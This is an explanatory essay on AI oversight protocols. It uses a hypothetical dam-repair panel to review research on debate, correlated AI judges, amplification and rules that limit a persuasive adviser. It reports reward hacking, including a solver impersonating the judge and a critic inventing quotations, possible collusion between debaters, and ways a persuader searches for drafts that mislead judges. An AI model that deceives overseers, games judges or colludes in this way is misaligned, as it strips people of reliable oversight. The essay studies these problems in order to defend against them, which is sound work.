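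Among the 242 people who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, against 46% for the rest. This doesn't prove that focusing on evidence made them more accurate, but the dam panel could easily ask members which measurement their vote depends on.

### Does debate make people more accurate?

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides the most encouraging evidence from human judges. The experiments involved 507 people and covered ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. About half the participants started with a false general belief about their topic. In the debate condition, each person chose between two specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. In the consultancy condition,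 a single AI argued for one statement and the person could question the AI.

| Protocol | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consultancy, one judge | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The three improvements after debate were statistically significant, but the benefit is less certain than the table suggests. The people who read debates started well below 50%, so some of their improvement could come from guessing again. The percentages also imply groups of only about 90 people for debate and 80 for consultancy, too few to be confident that the final scores of 57.6% and 48.8% really differ.

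Consultancy was also an easy protocol to beat. The consultant had to defend the false statement half the time, so a judge who believed everything it said would have scored 50%. Real advisers choose what to recommend and are often right. Recchia and colleagues argue that researchers should compare protocols with open consultancy, in which the AI chooses which answer to defend. In a preliminary experiment with 192 people, an AI model was right on 75% of the questions by itself. People who chatted with it were right on 69%, and people who also read one AI-written argument for each answer were right on 73%, so this short debate didn't beat accepting the model's answer. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using such a protocol had beaten open consultancy with a frontier model.

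In their main experiment, people grew more confident in wrong AI answers after researching them. This suggests a further problem for debate, because a judge who already knows which answer a trusted system favours may read both sides' speeches as support for it. To reduce this risk, the dam panel could hear both cases before learning which plan the adviser recommended, though the members might guess.

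The voting results come from regrouping judgments that people had made individually, so nobody in those groups had agreed to be bound by a vote. In the weighted version, the votes of more confident members counted for more. That makes sense here because judges were right 75% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, compared with 61% overall. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

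The debaters in these experiments were not trained against the judges and didn't know the judges' prior beliefs, so the results are closer to an ordinary error rate than to a worst-case one. The weighted vote would need particular care with a trained debater, because giving confident judges more weight gives the debater a reason to make the judges who support it certain.

### Training debaters against a judge

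The best evidence on what happens when debaters do learn from verdicts comes from Google DeepMind's experiments with an AI judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, one model learned to play both solver and critic on competition-style mathematics problems. The solver wrote a solution, and the critic argued that it was wrong. A weaker AI judge then voted eight times on whether the answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes that went to it, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. At first, the critic won through the sheer length of its arguments.

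Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained commentary that impersonated the judge. With a critic whose speeches had a word limit, the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stayed about the same, and the solver's accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

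Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stable accuracy is more useful than the extra two points, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

The critic had to keep learning too. In preliminary runs, keeping the critic fixed while the solver trained worked no better than having no critic. This suggests that a devil's advocate with a standard list of objections would work poorly, at least against an adviser that gets many attempts.

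The researchers told the critic to confirm correct solutions but rewarded it only for rejections, and by late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled over the wording of problems. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic began inventing quotations and errors, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the judge's weakness.

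A separate test bears on the assumption that lies are easier to refute than to defend. The researchers gave the critic the correct verdicts and trained it in one of two ways. It learned to classify solutions correctly when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, possibly because this judge was hard to sway or inconsistent. So a debater that can recognise the truth may still struggle to get it accepted.

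The blog post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* explains why the team tolerates a dishonest critic. After training, developers keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate, so the critic's tricks do little harm as long as they push the solver towards solutions that survive attack. The dam panel can't treat such tricks as mostly harmless, because its members read the critic's speech and vote on a real dam.

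The same post notes that debate works only if both sides are trying to win. Two copies of an adviser that share a goal could collude, with the opponent raising objections it knows will fail. The researchers hope to avoid this by starting from systems that aren't misaligned enough to collude. A panel that already distrusts its adviser can't assume this, so it might prefer an opponent from a different developer.

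Lennie Wells and colleagues (2026) had less success with a similar set-up. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that their solver also became more accurate, but their critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticisms, and reward hacking got worse over training. They used easier problems, which their starting model had nearly mastered. The DeepMind team thinks this is why Wells's team had to handicap the model by limiting its reasoning. It isn't clear whether that explains the different results.

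#### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Even without training, a critic doesn't always help. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, paired stronger AI models with weaker AI judges on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One copy of the stronger model proposed an answer, and another could agree or disagree with it. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives right and wrong answers equal weight, and made no difference in the other two.

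Elasky and colleagues think two conditions explain the split. The critic has to be better than the unaided judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge has to check the critic's claims. In one failed pairing, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It had started to summarise the critic's claims instead of testing them. This explanation is plausible but not established, because there were only five pairings and the three that succeeded were also the most capable.

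*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by the same three researchers, gives an example of each outcome. In one programming task, the proposed code accepted some impossible requests. The judge first approved it after running through the sample cases. The critic then offered a counterexample, a tree with three nodes and a requested total of 3, when the smallest possible total is 5. The judge checked the arithmetic and changed its verdict. In another task, the critic correctly warned that the code failed when the input was zero. The judge wrote out a table of checks that included a special case for zero, which the code did not have, and confidently dismissed the objection.

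The critic's opening speech provided almost all the benefit. Removing the later rebuttals changed few verdicts. Rebuttals might still matter in training, where debaters can learn to exploit the lack of a reply.

For the dam panel, this favours objections that turn a hard question into one the members can check themselves. Anyone can compare the dates of the seepage readings with the reservoir's records. But if the opponent says the simulation uses the wrong equation for flow through fractured rock, the head of finance hears two experts contradict each other and has no way to tell which is right.

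### Why extra judges add less than they seem to

The jury theorem supports adding more judges to make up for unreliable ones only if the judges make mistakes independently. A single persuader undermines that independence by giving every judge the same reasons to go wrong.

AI judges share many mistakes even without a persuader. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and measured how strongly the models' errors were correlated. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, the panel is worth about

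*n* = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*]

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that is about 2.2. As *k* grows, *n* approaches 1/*ρ*, so no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6 independent ones.

The majority of the nine-judge panel was right 72% of the time. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, which would be expected less than once if their errors were independent. Even their unanimous verdicts were right only 91% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy. People disagreed about many of the items, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable minority readings.

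Other tests found similar dependence between judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and differences in model family, prompt style or training didn't remove the shared errors. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tried all ten possible three-judge juries from their five best small models. The most accurate jury was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best judge alone. But in *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judge set-ups together beat every individual judge, even though they were worth only 2.6 independent votes.

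#### What a persuader does to a panel

These correlations come from cases that nobody had shaped to mislead the judges. A persuader can do more damage because it looks for messages that fool several judges at once. Suppose each draft has a 10% chance of misleading any given judge, independently of the others, and the adviser can tell which drafts will work:

| Drafts the adviser can try | Chance of misleading one judge | Chance of misleading three of five |
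| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 0.9% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 58% |
| 300 | nearly 100% | 92% |

The panel of five makes the persuader's task harder, but the persuader can overcome it by writing more drafts, even when the judges are fully independent. If the judges share all their blind spots, the panel adds no protection and the last column matches the middle one.

Tricks learned on one AI judge can also work on others. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against one kind of judge learned to write adversarial answers that also scored highly on widely used benchmarks with AI judges. So a persuader may not need to practise on every member of a panel.

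Human panels may be less uniform. By Kohli's measure, human annotators counted as between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, roughly twice as many as the models. But unlike the dam panel, those annotators hadn't all read a document by the same persuader.

#### Voting, discussion and mixed panels

If the adviser can win over only one or two members, the outcome can depend on how the panel combines its scores. *RoPoLL*, by Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, shows that when a panel averages its scores, one corrupted judge can distort the result without limit. The dam panel's scores stop at 30, but one member could still swing an average. If four members give a bad plan 17, 18, 18 and 19 points and the fifth gives it 30, the average is 20.4 and the plan passes. Under the panel's actual rule, each score of 20 or more counts as one vote for the plan, so it loses four to one. The paper's more robust way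 of averaging tolerates corruption of up to half the panel, but no such rule helps once the adviser has misled a majority.

Letting judges discuss the case can spread a mistake. Carro and colleagues also tested panels of AI judges, telling some to start from a true belief and others from a false one. In panels of three copies of the same model, minority judges with the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while those with the wrong answer switched to the right one 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. The correct minority judges switched more often even though they tended to be more confident.

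Panels that mixed different models showed the opposite pattern:

| Panel | Correct minority judges who gave way | Mistaken minority judges who switched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three, same model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Three, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven, same model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Seven, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Mixing made a statistically clear difference only in panels of seven. In those mixed panels, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. The judges were told what to believe, so judges that had worked out their own answers might defend them differently.

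Accuracy fell from 49% to 44% when panels of three copies had to reach a consensus. Laddha and colleagues likewise found that letting judges criticise one another's verdicts never beat the strongest judge working alone. The dam panel's final private vote therefore looks better than talking until everyone agrees.

It could also give its members different evidence so that their errors are less alike. If one engineer starts from the raw readings and the geologist from reports on similar dams, a misleading paragraph in the adviser's document no longer shapes everyone's first impression.

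### Letting the opponent overturn some answers

Another approach is to allow for judges' blind spots in the rules of the debate. Geoffrey Irving proposed one such rule in a 2025 post for the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). One debater, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and the other, Bob, argues that it is false. Before the debate, Bob marks some of the smaller questions that the judge might have to answer, up to a small fraction *ε* of all questions. Whenever a marked question comes up, he may replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.

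Suppose the judge is wrong on no more than that fraction. If Alice's claim is false and her case relies on the judge's mistakes, Bob can mark those questions and correct the answers. Alice can therefore win only with an argument that would hold up under any set of errors of that size. Irving showed that, if both debaters have unlimited ability, she wins if and only if such an argument exists.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions and *ε* is 1%, so Bob can overturn ten answers. If Alice's case depends on a single answer, Bob overturns it and she loses, even if she is right. If she has eleven arguments that each prove her claim and each rest on a different question, he can't defeat them all. The rule guards against accepting false claims, but it also rejects some true ones that have only one good argument behind them.

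Irving was less sure what happens with real debaters, whose ability is limited. Bob could mark only sets that he can describe efficiently, so he might miss some of the judge's blind spots. He also couldn't write down his choice for every possible question, so Irving suggested saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate and asking Cliff about each question as it comes up. Cliff starts from the same saved state every time, so he can't adapt his answers to the debate, and testing him on random questions shows whether he marks too many. However, Cliff might have to work out much of Bob's strategy in advance.

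Choosing *ε* is also hard without an answer key. One of Irving's suggestions is to raise *ε* until the system stops making progress on its task and then lower it slightly. This gives the most protection that still lets the system make progress, which may be less than the developers need.

The allowance also has to refer to a particular mix of questions, and trained debaters can steer towards questions very different from those people normally face. A reader of Irving's post pointed out that a broad mix can make the rule far too strict. Suppose the debate is about whether a particular computer program ever stops running, and the allowance covers a small fraction of questions about all possible programs. Every question relevant to this program would fit within that fraction, so Bob could overturn them all. Alice could then win only by proving her claim without the judge's help.

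The dam panel would have the same problem. If the allowance were 1% of all questions engineers normally answer, it would easily cover every question about this dam's foundation, and the opponent could block even a sound repair. If it were 1% of the questions in this debate, the opponent could overturn perhaps one or two answers, and the panel would have to assume that its members are right about nearly everything else the adviser chooses to ask them.

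## How much the rules narrow the attack surface

None of the rules so far protects the dam panel from every misleading message. But a rule can be worth having even if some tricks still work. The attack surface is the set of messages and moves that a protocol leaves open to a persuader. Rules can make it less dangerous by reducing any of three quantities:

- the number of messages the persuader can try
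- the share of those messages that would mislead the judges
- the damage that one success does

The panel can limit the persuader's number of tries by accepting only one plan and one reply. Random checks and a well-prepared critic lower the share of misleading messages that work. If one does work, grouting one section first limits the damage, because a failing repair could show up before the contractor has treated the whole dam.

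The same percentage cut can reduce the expected loss a lot or hardly at all, depending on which quantity is cut. Suppose again that each of an adviser's *N* drafts has an independent 2% chance of misleading the panel, and that the adviser can tell which ones will. If a bad repair causes a loss of 100 units, the expected loss from a bad plan is 100 × (1 − 0.98^*N*).

| What the rules do | Expected loss if the adviser starts with 100 drafts | With 1,000 drafts |
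| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 87 | 100 |
| Cut the number of drafts by 80% | 33 | 98 |
| Cut the share that mislead by 80% | 33 | 98 |
| Cut the damage by 80% | 17 | 20 |
| All three | 1.5 | 11 |

If the adviser writes 1,000 drafts, cutting only the number of drafts or only the share that mislead hardly helps, because at least one of the remaining drafts almost certainly works. Making both cuts lowers the adviser's chance of success to 55%. Limiting the damage helps just as much however many drafts the adviser writes.

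*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* sets a similar standard. By that standard, the problem of adversarial attacks would count as solved if nobody could practically use them to cause a catastrophe, even if an attacker could always trick an AI system into giving up 10% more in a trade.

Sometimes there is no way to limit the damage. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses plans for AI agents to do much of the research on making their successors safe. In most fields, later experiments expose earlier mistakes. But if an overly optimistic safety assessment leads a developer to release a dangerous system, the harm could come before anyone finds the mistake.

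### Several rules at once

Suppose each of three rules stops 80% of misleading messages. If the rules fail independently, only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of misleading messages get past all three. How much that helps depends on how many messages the persuader can test:

| Rules | Misleading messages that get through | Chance of success with 10 tries | With 100 tries | With 1,000 tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
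| One | 20% | 89% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Two | 4% | 34% | 98% | nearly 100% |
| Three | 0.8% | 8% | 55% | nearly 100% |
| Three that share a flaw | 5.4% | 42% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The last row assumes that 5% of misleading messages exploit a flaw that all three rules miss. For example, the dam panel's rubric, its critic and its random flood scenarios might all rely on the adviser's simulation, which uses readings from two dry years. Each rule still stops 80% of misleading messages overall, but together they let through nearly seven times as many as independent rules would. Adding more rules that rely on the same simulation can't bring the share that gets through below 5%, and an adviser that already knows about the flaw can get a misleading message through on its first try.

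A panel that tested these three rules separately would find that each stops 80% of misleading messages, and might wrongly conclude that only 0.8% get past all three. To find the shared flaw, the panel has to test all three rules on the same misleading messages. Adding a rule that relies on different evidence, such as new measurements taken with the reservoir full, would also help more than adding another check on the simulation.

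### Counting the possible messages

Limiting a persuader to a short list of messages helps even if their chances of success aren't independent. If there are *M* possible messages, and each misleads the panel in at most a fraction *e* of cases, then in any particular case

P(at least one misleads) ≤ *M* × *e*

If the adviser can only tick one of eight boxes, and each choice misleads the panel in at most 0.1% of cases, even a perfect persuader succeeds at most 0.8% of the time. It can reach 0.8% only if no two boxes mislead the panel in the same case. This limit assumes that the adviser doesn't also choose which cases reach the panel. If it does, it could exceed the limit by bringing only cases in which one of the boxes misleads the panel.

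*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proves the same bound for analysts who repeatedly test their ideas on one reserved dataset. The analyst learns something about the data from each result, and after enough results she may find an idea that fits only by accident. If the results so far contain *k* bits of information, there are at most 2^*k* histories she could react to, so the risk of an accidental fit grows by at most that factor.

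The dam panel could use this to decide how much to tell an adviser whose plan it rejects. Suppose any plan written without feedback has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting one of the panel's blind spots. Three yes-or-no verdicts can come out in eight ways, so the limit for the next plan is eight times as high, or 0.08%. After ten verdicts it is about 10%. But if the panel returns all five members' scores out of 30, a single rejection can take almost 29 million forms, and the bound no longer guarantees anything.

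Free text has the same problem. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ sequences of ten words, so to keep *M* × *e* below 1%, the panel would have to show that each sequence misleads it less than once in 10⁴² cases. When the bound is above 100%, counting messages can't rule out that the adviser will succeed, though the adviser may still fail.

Several short messages can add up to a long one. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose limiting a possibly dangerous AI system to a list of answers that people believe are safe. They warn that two systems with 32 safe answers each can produce 1,024 combinations, some of which might be dangerous. If the dam adviser ticks one of eight boxes in each of four rounds, the panel has to consider 4,096 possible sequences.

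### Showing judges only small pieces

An adviser that can only tick boxes cannot explain a repair. Christiano's proposals would let overseers handle complicated problems while limiting what any one person sees.

*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, an essay on Christiano's approach, distinguishes high-bandwidth from low-bandwidth oversight. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day to read what she can of a problem, and may pass parts of it to others. A low-bandwidth overseer sees only inputs from a limited set, though she can send the rest of the problem to other overseers without seeing it.

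In *Universality and Security Amplification*, Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ inputs would contain no attack (a message that makes a careful overseer stop cooperating honestly). He felt unsafe assuming this for 10³⁰ inputs and was unsure about the range between. That range corresponds to messages of roughly 10 to 38 words in typical English.

People could partly test the lower figure. Christiano estimated that one person writing a question every 30 seconds would produce about 200,000 in a working year, so ten people would need about 50 years to reach 100 million. He also guessed that a deliberate search would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random questions do, which would cut the time to between a few weeks and five years.

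Security amplification, Christiano's name for building groups that are harder to attack than their members, works only if each piece is simpler than the whole question. Christiano measures the complexity of a question *Q* as

*k(Q)* = −log₂ *µ(Q)*

where *µ(Q)* is the probability that a person would produce *Q* while choosing questions at random by some harmless method. A question with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a complexity of 10 bits.

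A piece is simpler than the whole if it could have come from many different questions. If each question splits into 16 pieces, every piece has to lose about five bits, so that someone who sees it has less than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the original question. "Is the May reading higher than the April one?" easily passes this test. "Will the new drain cope if a flood opens the cracks that the grout missed?" probably doesn't, because it could hardly be about any other plan.

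#### What the pieces leave out

People can use some of their knowledge only when they see a whole problem. A translator who sees one word at a time translates worse, and if the task is split far enough, a group might know only to consult a dictionary. Christiano accepted that groups would lose some abilities but hoped they could make up for this by consulting outside sources, including human experts.

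*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* offers a useful test of whether a task can still be done after such splitting. If the set of inputs is finite, someone could record the overseer's response to each one in a table. Anyone who doubts that a group of such tables could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could do it.

Christiano's evidence that splitting can work includes a game in which two debaters argue about what a picture shows. One might say it's a cat because it has pointy ears, then defend this with simpler claims about lines and angles. If they end up disagreeing about one pixel, the judge is allowed to look at it. After three rounds, Christiano thought the honest debater could win quite easily. But a pixel can settle the dispute in that game, while the dam panel has to weigh several uncertain claims together.

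The research organisation Ought (2020) tested splitting an argument among judges. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews, wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and supported it with smaller claims and quotations. Another expert chose quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge then saw only one step, and the group accepted a claim only if every step seemed likely to be valid.

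With cutoffs chosen after the results were known, the group accepted one of 25 false claims but rejected 14 of 24 true ones. With less favourable cutoffs, it accepted about a third of the false claims and rejected half of the true ones. Judges who saw a claim without any argument did no better than chance, so the arguments helped, though not reliably.

Some mistakes came directly from the missing context. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, with supporting quotations in which the characters were "kids" and "brats". The whole review made clear that they were immature adults, but the expert rebutting the claim couldn't find a short quotation that showed it.

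Splitting a question seems to work best when the pieces are nearly separate. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had an AI model divide difficult questions into smaller ones, pass on those it was unsure about and combine the answers. Compared with people working without help, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on a reading test and 10 on a test of factual search, but didn't rise on three tests of detecting deception. Xu and colleagues think this was because the smaller questions were about the topic of a conversation rather than whether the AI in it was being deceptive. The groups of questions were small, so the exact gains are uncertain. Still, the result is a reason not to let the dam adviser divide up its own case, because it could leave out the question that matters most.

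Splitting a task into parts can also move errors to the step where the parts are combined. In *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), AI agents worked out how value-added tax applied to transactions. The system made 49 or 56 mistakes, depending on the set-up, when each agent handled a wide part of the task, and 34 when the parts were narrower. With the narrowest parts it made 46 mistakes, 39 of them at the final combining step.

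Splitting work very finely can succeed on the right task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that divides a task into the smallest possible steps, corrects errors along the way and discards outputs whose form suggests a mistake by the model. This is encouraging for parts of the dam panel's work, such as checking the plan's arithmetic. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that some pieces of a hard question remain matters of judgment on which experts disagree. For example, judging whether another dam is comparable to this one is still hard when it is treated as a separate question.

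### How hard training pushes against the overseer

The way developers train an adviser also affects how many messages it can try. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* gives rough, subjective ratings of how able and how motivated different methods would make a system to exploit an AI overseer:

| Method | Ability | Incentive | Overall risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward the system for a learned measure of approval, as in RLHF | Medium | High | High |
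| Use debate or similar protocols to reward it | Medium | High | High |
| Train it to imitate examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitate, then let the model consult copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Use the AI overseer only to audit the system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

An adviser trained to copy good engineers' plans gains nothing during training from finding the panel's blind spots, but imitation alone reaches only about human ability. A model that consults copies of itself might do better, and it has an incentive to avoid questions that would mislead them, but one bad answer could spread through the group. Auditing is also not fully separate from training, because developers may change or abandon a training run when an audit goes badly.

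*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) shows that how often a model tries a loophole can greatly affect whether it learns to exploit it. The experiment used an AI judge built to accept any mathematical answer outside the usual answer box. One model gave enough such answers to earn about 300 undeserved approvals, and was exploiting the loophole from step 150 of training. Another gave only five such answers in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit it.

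However, weaker optimisation isn't always safer. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares changing a model's weights, selecting among its outputs and rewriting its instructions. A small change can be enough if the model already comes close to a trick that works. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that selection alone leads to reward hacking when the highest-scoring output is picked from a large enough set.

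Armstrong and O'Rourke propose removing the reward for persuasion altogether. People usually read the system's answer, and the system then gets no reward. Occasionally, at random, the answer stays hidden, and an automatic process later rewards the system according to how accurate the answer was. The system therefore never gets rewarded for misleading a reader. However, someone has to find out what happened in the hidden cases. To train an adviser this way to predict leakage after grouting, the water authority would sometimes have to grout a dam without reading the prediction.

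### A panel with rules against one without

No protocol is perfectly safe, so an overseer has to compare a panel that has rules with one that doesn't. A rule that only forbids certain messages can't raise the worst-case error rate, provided the judges respond to the remaining messages as they did before. This is because every message the persuader can still send was also allowed without the rule.

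A rule may achieve little if persuaders can switch tactics or need only one gap in the rules, but these objections don't show that it does harm. A rule does harm if it makes judges less careful or prevents honest persuaders from making their case.

#### Persuaders move to whatever is unregulated

Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval concentrates an AI system's remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. A new rule could have the same effect by removing the errors that are easy to see.

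Suppose that selective readings mislead the dam panel 40% of the time, inflated savings 35% and vague precedents 10%. If the panel bans selective readings, the adviser switches to inflated savings, and its success rate falls only to 35%, even if nearly all earlier advisers relied on selective readings. If the panel also bans inflated savings, the rate falls to 10%. So the benefit of a rule depends on how well the persuader's next-best tactic works, not on how often earlier advisers used the banned one.

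When rules block one tactic, a persuader that shifts to another usually loses some of its effect. The length and speed limits in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments reduced the AI's effect by about 30%, and a panel without such limits would face the full effect.

#### One gap is enough

A persuader may not need to be more capable than the judge to find a gap. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* describes a program that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go system, in 97% of games after training with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

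This objection is strong against rules that rely on judges to notice errors in free text. Reducing the share of messages that succeed may only delay an adviser that can search widely and predict the panel's reactions. But some limits hold however capable the adviser is. It can't send a ninth message when the rules allow only eight, predict a fair coin toss or make the contractor grout more than the section the panel has approved. Criteria give partial protection as long as they remain hard to fake. As the adviser becomes more capable, the panel should rely more on limits like these and less on its members' skill at spotting mistakes.

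#### Rules can create false confidence

Suppose an adviser gets a bad plan past a panel without rules 30% of the time. The contractor then tries the repair on one section, which exposes 80% of the bad plans that the panel approved, so 6% of bad plans survive both steps. Now suppose that new rules cut the panel's error rate to 10%:

| Panel | Bad plans that survive |
| --- | --- |
| No rules, with the trial section | 6% |
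| Rules, with the trial section | 2% |
| Rules, without the trial section | 10% |

If the panel trusts its rules enough to skip the trial, it ends up worse off than it was before it had rules. It can prevent this by making the trial part of the rules.

Confidence can also come from counting the same evidence several times. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each suggest an AI system is safe but all depend on the same unproven assumption. Anyone who treats them as independent will be far too confident. A panel could make the same mistake if a plan passes six rubric items that all depend on the adviser's simulation.

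#### Rules burden honest speakers too

In Ought's experiment, the cutoffs that blocked 24 of 25 false claims also blocked 14 of 24 true ones. Defences for AI systems can similarly cause errors on inputs that aren't attacks. One defence lowered a face classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs from 99.4% to 94%.

Whether the strict cutoffs are worth the burden depends on how common false claims are and how harmful each kind of error is. With Ought's nearly even mix of true and false claims, the cutoffs do better than accepting every claim if accepting a false claim is at least 0.6 times as harmful as rejecting a true one. If 90% of claims were true, the cutoffs would block about 53 true claims for every 10 false ones, so they would do better only if accepting a false claim were more than five times as harmful as rejecting a true one.

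A failed dam does far more harm than a delayed repair, so the dam panel can justify strict rules. But each sound plan it rejects leaves the dam seeping. When a plan fails a rule, the panel could ask for one specific piece of evidence instead of rejecting it. That would help an honest adviser whose first case was incomplete, but it would also give a dishonest one another try, so the panel should allow it only once.
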